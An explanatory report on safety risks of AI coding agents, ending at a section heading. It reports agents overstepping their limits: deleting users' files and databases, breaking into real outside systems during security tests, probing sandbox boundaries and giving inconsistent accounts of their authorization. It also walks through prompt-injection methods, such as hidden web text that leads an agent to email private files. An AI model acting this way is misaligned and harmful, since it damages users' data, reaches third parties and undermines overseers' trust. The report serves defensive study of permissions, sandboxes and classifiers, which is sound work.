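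The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. The developer calculated that 7,332 of these belonged to the old copy and the other 48,218 to the live project. The deletion also damaged the local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. After the script finished, the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

The only source for this account is the developer's Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes as deleted. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is still credible, because a cleanup script that treats links as folders will do this.

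Deleting the old copy was part of the job, so removing the agent's permission to delete would have made the task impossible. Limiting the agent to the mirror folder could have worked, but only if the operating system applied the limit to each file's real location. Checking only the text of each path would have allowed the deletions, because every path began with the mirror folder's name.

Other agents have made similar mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. The model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that normally holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off its protections. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire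 profile directory during routine backup* reports that this newer model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

### Access that nobody knew about

In each of these deletions, the agent was doing ordinary work for its user. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where the task itself was to break into a computer. Anthropic was testing its models on simulated targets in environments that an outside partner had built. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

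| Model | Outcome for outsiders |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into an outside system and read one person's private information |

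Anthropic intended the models to attack only the simulation, but the network also gave them access to the internet. Their context included a false statement that they had no internet access, which, as text, could not block connections.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The September assessment still gives the configuration error as the immediate cause, but adds that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When the researchers showed Mythos 5 the tool results from its run one at a time, it judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, its reasoning had clearly acknowledged this in only three places. The early version of Opus 4.6 is a partial exception because it tried eight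 times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

In the same month as Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's experiments also give a reason to distrust explanations like the PocketOS agent's. The researchers stopped copies of the Opus 4.7 run partway through and asked the model whether it was authorized to access the company's system. It answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the authorization did not cover one. The facts were the same for both questions, so an agent's account of its own reasons can depend heavily on how someone asks.

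### The argument in four premises

These cases are examples of a more general argument:

1. Any step in a run may be wrong.
2. A run has many steps, and an agent that meets an obstacle tends to try another route.
3. Permissions limit what a wrong step can do.
4. The effects often arrive before anyone can look.

If all this is true, an agent that runs enough times with broad permissions will cause serious damage, and narrower permissions will reduce that damage even if the model never improves.

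Any step may be wrong, but most wrong steps are harmless, like the `sed` command that matched nothing. The argument depends on some wrong steps being destructive, and the deletions show that some are. They don't show what proportion, because reports of disasters don't include the number of runs that went well.

The claim about obstacles is more open to question. Agents are often useful because they try another route, as when the agent repairing `primes.py` switched from `python` to `python3`. This becomes dangerous when the other route needs more access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this by offering agents several simulated tools, each sufficient for the task but with different levels of access. Agents built on many different models chose more powerful tools than they needed, either immediately or after a weaker tool had temporarily failed. In 544 scenarios of this kind,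 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*. The choice between tools is less clear-cut in real systems, so the percentages may not apply there.

Instructions don't reliably stop agents from choosing tools with more access than they need. Telling an agent to use the least powerful tool helps only slightly after repeated failures, according to a result cited in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). The paper itself finds that the instruction works better when the agent can also see how much access each tool has.

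Anthropic's experiments suggest that the length of a run matters too. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers gave it a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

Models differ greatly in how often they try to get around a restriction that blocks their task. Anthropic gave several models ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in about 60%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The behavior is therefore avoidable, and developers can probably train most agents out of it.

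The limit set by permissions is real, but it can be much higher than the owner believes. If an agent can read a file that contains a token, it has the token's permissions as well as its own. Write $R$ for everything the agent can reach after using every credential it can find, and $d(a)$ for the damage from action $a$. The worst single step then costs

$$D_{\max} = \max_{a \in R} d(a)$$

The maximum is taken over $R$, which covers everything the agent can actually reach, even if nobody meant to grant that access. At PocketOS, $R$ included the production database because one file was in the wrong place. In Anthropic's tests, it included much of the internet. An owner who checks only the agent's own settings will miss both kinds of access.

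Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS, and the cleanup script's 103 seconds would have been enough only for someone watching the screen. But often the problem is that nobody looks. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to notice. The company found the first three cases in July, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs, and the fourth, from January, only in August. The affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

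Developers can also delay the effects of an agent's actions. The agent's deletion request to Railway took effect at once, even though deletions through Railway's website already had a 48-hour waiting period. Railway has since added the same delay for requests from programs. Delays matter most for actions that nobody can undo, which Waghmare and Sufi found to be common.

### Ten events in a million commands

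The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent issues one destructive command in every 100,000, each task takes 200 commands, and a company gives its agents 5,000 tasks a year. The expected number of destructive events is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 200 \times 5{,}000 = 10$$

What those ten events cost depends on what the commands can reach. The amounts below are also invented.

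| What the agent can reach | Cost of one event | Ten events | One event, with a model ten times as reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposable copy of the project | $50 | $500 | $50 |
| The project, with a separate backup | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| The live database and its backups | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |

The more reliable model with access to the live database still costs 25 times as much as the less reliable one that can reach only a backed-up project. A company with these numbers should restrict the model's permissions before it pays for a better model.

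The risk would also be hard to notice from personal experience. Only one task in 500 would go badly wrong, so a developer who gives the agent two tasks every working day would expect about one failure a year, and would have a 37% chance of getting through 500 tasks without any. Many users could therefore report that broad access had never caused them trouble.

The calculation assumes that the rate of destructive commands is the same whatever the agent can reach, which may be wrong. An agent with narrow permissions gets more "access denied" errors, and agents become more likely to choose a powerful tool after failures. Narrow permissions could therefore lead an agent to attempt more dangerous commands. This matters little if the attempts fail, but a forgotten access token in a readable file could let one succeed.

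### Objections

People with the same access make the same mistakes. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume and described it as their own error. In 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored there if it hadn't kept a backup with another company.

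Abdelwahab replies that people know the difference between staging and production and stop to ask for help after a mistake, whereas agents tend to keep going. This gives people too much credit, as his own company's customer shows. It is also a little unfair to agents, since the one that deleted the 48,000 files reported it to the developer afterwards.

The objection is correct, and it weakens the claim that agents are especially dangerous. Supporting that claim would require comparing how often people and agents make destructive mistakes on the same tasks, and a collection of incidents isn't enough to make that comparison. Agents do work faster and in larger numbers, so they could cause more destructive events in total even with a lower error rate per command. The case for least privilege still holds, because security engineers developed the principle for people and ordinary programs.

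Better models should make fewer mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. In Anthropic's simulated version of its test incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the test was designed to provoke harm. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

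However, the rate rose from 22% for Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8 before it fell. People also tend to trust better models with more work and wider access. If the error rate falls to a tenth while the number of commands grows tenfold, the company in the calculation still has ten events a year.

The most practical objection to narrow access is that it makes agents less useful. Supervising an agent that has to ask for access to every folder can take longer than doing the work without it. *Authorization Architectures* recommends judging methods of limiting access by the attacks they prevent, how often they block legitimate actions, and how much they burden users. Risky tool calls can also drop because the agent gave up on the task, so *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools* measures completed tasks as well.

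Anthropic faced a similar choice when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practiced on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure without working around the obstacle. The company worried that this training made the model lazy. Employees found the version without it much more usable, and Anthropic released that version. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake, and no longer thinks they did much to cause laziness. The released version had also been trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which may be what employees liked about it.

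Some safeguards barely reduce an agent's usefulness. Neither a separate backup nor a 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent blocks any of the agent's commands. If that delay had applied to requests from programs, the PocketOS agent would still have made the same wrong guess with the same token, but Crane could have undone the deletion.

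## Instructions hidden in tool results

No outsider caused those file and database deletions, but an outsider can deliberately cause a wrong step by planting a sentence in something an agent will read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model treats the outsider's text in a tool result as an instruction. The outsider doesn't need a password or access to the user's computer, only a way to put text in a web page, email or shared file that the agent opens.

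### Why the model can't just ignore them

The model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in the same context. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison as saying that everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". That sequence includes the role labels. Training can make the model much less likely to follow an instruction in a tool message, but nothing in the calculation of the next token rules it out.

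Database programmers had a similar problem when website visitors typed database commands into a form meant for their names. The programmers solved it by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never executes what the visitor typed. A language model has only one input, so this solution isn't available.

The model also has to use tool results, such as the error message that led it to switch from `python` to `python3`. Some results contain instructions that the agent should follow. If a project's README gives the command for running the tests, the user probably wants the agent to run it. An instruction's position in the context therefore doesn't show whether it is an attack. The model has to predict whether the user would want the action, and that prediction can be wrong.

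### Misuse, mistakes and injection

OpenAI uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly than this report does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that a "direct" injection is a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions, while an "indirect" one arrives through a tool. This report counts only the indirect kind as prompt injection and treats the direct kind as a form of misuse.

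| | Who wants the harmful action? | Where does it start? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | The user's message |
| Mistake | Nobody | The model's prediction, as at PocketOS |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | A tool result |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against injection, because the injected action, such as forwarding an email, is often harmless in itself. Making the model more accurate helps, but an attacker can search for wording that causes an error. *Agents of Chaos* describes a closely related problem, in which some agents obeyed strangers who wrote to them directly.

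### A caterer's web page

Suppose the user organising the workshop for 40 people asks the agent to find a caterer near the hall and enter the price in the budget. The agent has search, shell and email tools. A file on the computer lists the participants' names, addresses and allergies. The run might go like this:

1. The agent searches for caterers and gets a list of links.
2. It opens a page with menus and prices. Somebody has added a sentence to the page in text too faint for visitors to notice. It looks like a routine condition for getting a quote, and it gives an email address for the guest list.
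3. The model calls the shell to read the participants' file.
4. It emails the file to that address.
5. It enters the price in the budget and produces a closing message that names the caterer.

Every call fits its schema and is within the agent's permissions. The budget is correct, so a completion check would pass. Steps 3 and 4 look like part of the job, since people send caterers lists of allergies. The email is in the record, but the user has no reason to read the record of a run that seems to have gone well.

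Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar example, in which an agent is summarising an inbox and the hidden text is in an email. It points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them, without having to choose a victim.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists the three things that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In the example, these are the participants' file, the caterer's page and the email tool, and removing any one of them prevents the theft.

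| Remedy | What it cuts | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search in a separate run that can't read the file | Private data | Some convenience, since only the price should pass to the main run |
| Open only sites the user has listed | Untrusted content | Caterers the user doesn't already know |
| Allow email only to the 40 participants, and block other outgoing traffic | The way out | Messages to the caterer |

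Each of these defenses is easy to get wrong. If the separate run returns its whole report instead of a number, the report can include the planted sentence. A site on the user's list may publish reviews by strangers. Blocking email alone isn't enough, since web requests can leak data too. Requiring approval for every email would also stop leaks by email, provided the user reads each message before approving it.

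Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools, so few users will want to give that up. Restricting the agent's ability to send data out usually sacrifices the least. It also follows the principle of least privilege, because the budget job never required emailing strangers.

The trifecta covers data theft alone. An attacker who wants to destroy files needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete them, even if the agent can't send data out.

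### EchoLeak

In 2025, the company Aim Security found all three elements in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an organisation's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit the flaw, known as EchoLeak, by sending an email. Copilot followed instructions in the text it retrieved. In the researchers' demonstration, it then fetched data from beyond that email and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The user didn't have to click on anything, and *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack as the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of this kind in a production system.

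Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed its service and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a widely used product was open to the attack, but not that anybody lost data.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that also began with an email and had Copilot search the user's inbox. Copilot then put the results into a link as invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click to send data out. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

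A third case shows how hard such a leak can be to notice. ShadowLeak, a flaw researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit the attacker's web address with the data attached. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in any log on the user's computer or company network, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

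Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. Another attack poisoned an agent's memory, the text it stores and reads again in later runs.

### Measured attack rates in late 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's September document. One test used a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from those that had worked well across several models in public competitions. The attackers' aims include stealing data, destroying it and making payments. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

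| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison may favour some models, because their developers may have had extra safeguards switched on.

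A rate of 0.1% sounds close to solved, but it applies to a fixed set of attacks. The same document reports much higher rates for the same model when the attacker can adapt:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Success per attempt, no injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version, trained for longer | 56.87% | 12.80% |
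| Controlling a computer by screen and mouse | Automated attacker that adapts to the test cases | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | Attacks written for the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

The successful attacks behind the 57% were all against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's service passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter detects that it is about cybersecurity, which happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter, a safeguard against a different danger, therefore increased the risk from hidden instructions. Fable's result probably makes it look somewhat safer than it is, because the filter had removed many of the attacks before they reached it. Rerouting does not fully explain the attacker's 91% success rate against Opus 5,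 because some of those attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful because it trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them noticed, so 57% is a poor estimate of everyday risk. But many people can study a popular coding agent at home for as long as they like.

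The zero for browsing may also understate the risk. If 2.7% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 110 would still find none about one time in twenty. More importantly, the testers reused attacks written for an older model. How often attacks succeed depends on the attacks as well as the model, and attacks keep improving. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a hopeful conclusion from a similar zero, across 129 scenarios, while noting OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. It also reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts. By September that rate was 4.8%, probably because the test now covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

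OpenAI's figures are less detailed. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the company's October result, which implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. In August the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because the attacks differ. PromptArmor, an outside security company, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

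### Retries and long reading lists

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measurements for an older model that can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | Measured | Formula with $q$ = 4.7% |
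|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured average rises more slowly than the formula predicts because attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and fail all hundred times in others. Even so, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 13 times as often as one with a single attempt. VentureBeat reports the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

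The attacker doesn't have to be the one who repeats the attempt. An agent that reads 300 pages for a research report makes many attempts on the attacker's behalf. Suppose, to invent a number, that one page in a hundred contains a planted instruction. At OpenAI's rate of 2.9%, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.029)^{300} \approx 8\%$$

An attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes would expect about 29 successes at that rate, or one if the rate were 0.1%. The attack could therefore be worthwhile for the attacker even when the risk to each user is small.

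Test results can also overstate the risk, because developers test with attacks that have already proved effective, and most web pages contain none. TechRepublic rightly warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach. To calculate that probability, a company would also need to know how often its agents encounter an attack, which is much harder to measure.

### Training models to resist

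Developers' first defense against injection is to train models to resist it. They collect attacks, run the model on them, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI generates attacks automatically with GPT-Red, a model that it trained through self-play. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks. The second rate is about 75 times the first, though the ratio is rough because the two sets of attacks differ. The gap still fits the argument above, since a model can safely distrust a user's claim to have special authority but has to act on much of what its tools return.

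*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on a larger number of attacks left them easier to hijack. The suggested reason is that a large collection may contain many repeats of the same attack. A developer could then see agents fail less often against that attack while they remain vulnerable to others.

Other defences of this type are added around the model. Anthropic runs probes that inspect each tool result for likely injections before the model acts on it. In Claude Code's default permission mode, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. The probes alone reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%. Microsoft uses "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text to help the model recognise it.

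All of these methods make attacks less likely to succeed, and they limit the user little because the agent can still do every kind of task. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that they provide no formal guarantees and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The jump from 9% to 57% with a stronger attacker illustrates this vulnerability.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

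The second reply leaves the model as it is and changes the harness. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that carries out the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For the caterer job, the privileged model might write:

```python
page = open_page(search("caterers near the hall"))
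price = quarantined_model("price per head, as a number", page)
update_budget(price)
```

The program contains no email, and the sentence on the caterer's page can't add one, because the model that reads the page can only fill in the value of `price`. In effect, CaMeL has a model write a new workflow for each request before any untrusted data comes in.

Even when the steps are fixed, planted text could change the recipient's address if the task includes sending an email. The interpreter, the program that executes the code, therefore tracks where every value came from and checks this against a policy before each tool call. If an address came from a web page and the attachment is a private file, the policy can forbid the call. Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection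 deterministically, meaning by fixed rules instead of a model's prediction.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure than spotlighting, offering the model fewer tools, or "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The same paper considers systems of several agents, where text planted in a database can pass from one agent to the next. CaMeL treats that text as untrusted at every agent.

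The protection covers the agent's actions but doesn't ensure that the information it uses is correct. A planted sentence could still make the quarantined model return $9 instead of $12, and the wrong price would go into the budget.

CaMeL also makes an agent fail some tasks it could otherwise complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its performance on ordinary tasks "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss in performance comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Which tasks are hard to do this way matters more than the average. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Maria's latest email requests, the steps are in the email, and the privileged model can't plan them without reading it. Debugging is awkward for the same reason. In the repair of `primes.py`, the third command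 depended on the error from the second, so a planner that couldn't read program output would have had to include `python3` as a fallback from the start.

Even with better planning, a security policy will still block some legitimate actions. Suppose the user does want to email the caterer the list of allergies. The list is private and the caterer's address has to come from a web page, so the legitimate email sends the same kind of data to the same kind of address as the theft. A policy strict enough to stop the theft will block this email too, unless the user confirms the address.

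## Approvals, sandboxes and stopping an agent from outside

When a tool call needs approval, the harness holds it back until a person or another program accepts it, as when the user is asked to confirm the caterer's address. A sandbox restricts which files and networks a command can reach. An outside stop ends the run or cuts off the agent's access without relying on the model. All three act between the command the model predicts and its effect, so they can limit the damage even when the model is wrong.

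| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Commands that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Wrong commands that look routine | Waiting, and attention that wears off |
| Sandbox | Access to files and networks outside a boundary | Damage inside the boundary, and tools that run elsewhere | Setup, and commands that fail for lack of access |
| Outside stop | Further steps | Effects that have already happened | Half-finished work |

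### Asking the user each time

For a long time, Claude Code by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. The harness shows the call and waits for the user to accept it, reject it, or add an allowlist rule that accepts matching commands from then on. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

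Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The figure alone is weak evidence of this. In the invented company described earlier, one command in 100,000 was destructive, so even a perfect reviewer would have approved almost every command.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor run it as a coding study, and the testers didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may reject such commands more often. But the stakes were just as low at the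 start of a session, so low stakes don't explain the decline.

Allowlists reduce the number of prompts, though they are easy to make too broad. A rule for one test command is fairly safe, but a rule for any command that starts with `python` lets the agent run any program it has written, including one that deletes the folder. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were as broad as the `python` one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

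### A classifier instead of the user

In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team plans. The harness skips review for calls that can't change anything, calls that match a narrow allowlist rule, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. It suspends allowlist rules as broad as the `python` one. A language model acting as a classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block a call. If it decides to block, it reviews the call again and reasons before making a final decision.

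The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. This keeps text planted in tool results away from the classifier and prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. But the classifier also can't check where a value came from. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

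Anthropic measured the error rates of an early version on three sets of commands:

| Error | Quick answer only | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless call (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an action that went beyond the user's request (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed data theft (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

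Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have added very little. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

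The hypothetical company runs a million commands a year, ten of them destructive. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers would let through eight or nine of the ten. Auto mode would let through one or two, assuming it misses between 11% and 17% of destructive commands. It would also block about 4,000 harmless commands, so well over 99% of its blocks would be false alarms.

Sending every block to the user would soon bring back the fatigue, so auto mode returns the block to the model as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Cursor, which makes the coding agent in the PocketOS case, has a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The user is interrupted at least once in only about 7%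 of chats that use this classifier.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much less favourable result from an outside test, which used 128 ambiguous scenarios about running live computer systems. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because many were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the 81% doesn't apply to ordinary use. But the test does show a weakness in assuming that edits inside a project are safe, since a settings file there can control a live service. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

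### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code up to early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. The study uses "turn" for what this report calls a run. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

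People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of runs, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in instead of approving each action. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action.

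Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from that conclusion, but the experiment with paid testers supports part of it. If people catch so few dangerous commands when they review them one at a time, they lose little by giving up the prompts. It is less clear whether interruptions are a good replacement. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage is not among the five most common reasons. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The two trends are averages, so the people who approve everything automatically aren't necessarily the ones who interrupt.

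An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act. That is soon enough for a bad edit, which the user can reverse, but too late for an email or the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Requiring fewer approvals and interrupting more often therefore probably improves oversight of work that can be undone, but weakens oversight of everything else.

A harness could ask for approval only before irreversible actions. In a separate sample of about a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a task of 200 commands would produce one or two prompts, few enough for someone to read properly. However, the percentage is Claude's own estimate, and the harness would have to recognise irreversible calls before they run, which is difficult with a shell.

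Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its pauses, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches. In 12% it requested missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval. Pausing to request a credential would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But whether the model pauses depends on its own prediction, so it is least likely to pause when it is confidently wrong.

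### What a sandbox covers

A sandbox limits what a command can do, whether or not anyone notices that the command is wrong. In Codex, the operating system enforces these limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the usual defaults: commands can change files only in the current project and in temporary folders, they can't change the project's Git history, and they have no network access. If the agent repairing `primes.py` tried to delete the user's documents folder, the operating system would block the command and the model would receive an error. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that any program a command starts, such as a test runner, inherits the same limits.

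Codex has a separate setting for when to ask the user for approval. With the policy "on-request", commands inside the sandbox run without prompts, and Codex asks only when a command needs to go beyond it. This avoids much of the problem of approval fatigue. With "never", Codex doesn't ask at all, but the sandbox still applies.

Inside the boundary, the agent can still ruin every file it is allowed to change. The defaults also restrict writing more than reading, so users have to add a rule to make a password file unreadable. With the network off, a command that finds a token can't send it anywhere or use it on a remote service, so the PocketOS deletion would have failed. But many jobs need some network access, and data can leave through any site the user allows. Codex can restrict commands to listed sites and tries to block domain names that point to private addresses, but an attacker may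 be able to change where a name points after the check. OpenAI recommends stricter network controls for anyone worried about this.

The largest gap is in tools that Codex doesn't supply, because the sandbox, as Bolin notes, applies only to Codex's own shell tool. A tool from a Model Context Protocol server runs in a separate program, possibly on another company's computer, and that program has to enforce its own limits. Such a tool could delete files that the shell can't touch, or send email when the shell has no network access. Codex always asks for approval when one of these tools carries the "destructive" hint described earlier, but that hint can be wrong.

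The drawback of a sandbox is mostly inconvenience. Installing a package fails if the network is off, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability. Frustrated users may switch the sandbox off. The cloud version of Codex avoids some of this with a setup phase that can use the network and any stored passwords to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the passwords and, by default, disconnects the network before the model issues its first command.

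### Telling the model to stop, and stopping it

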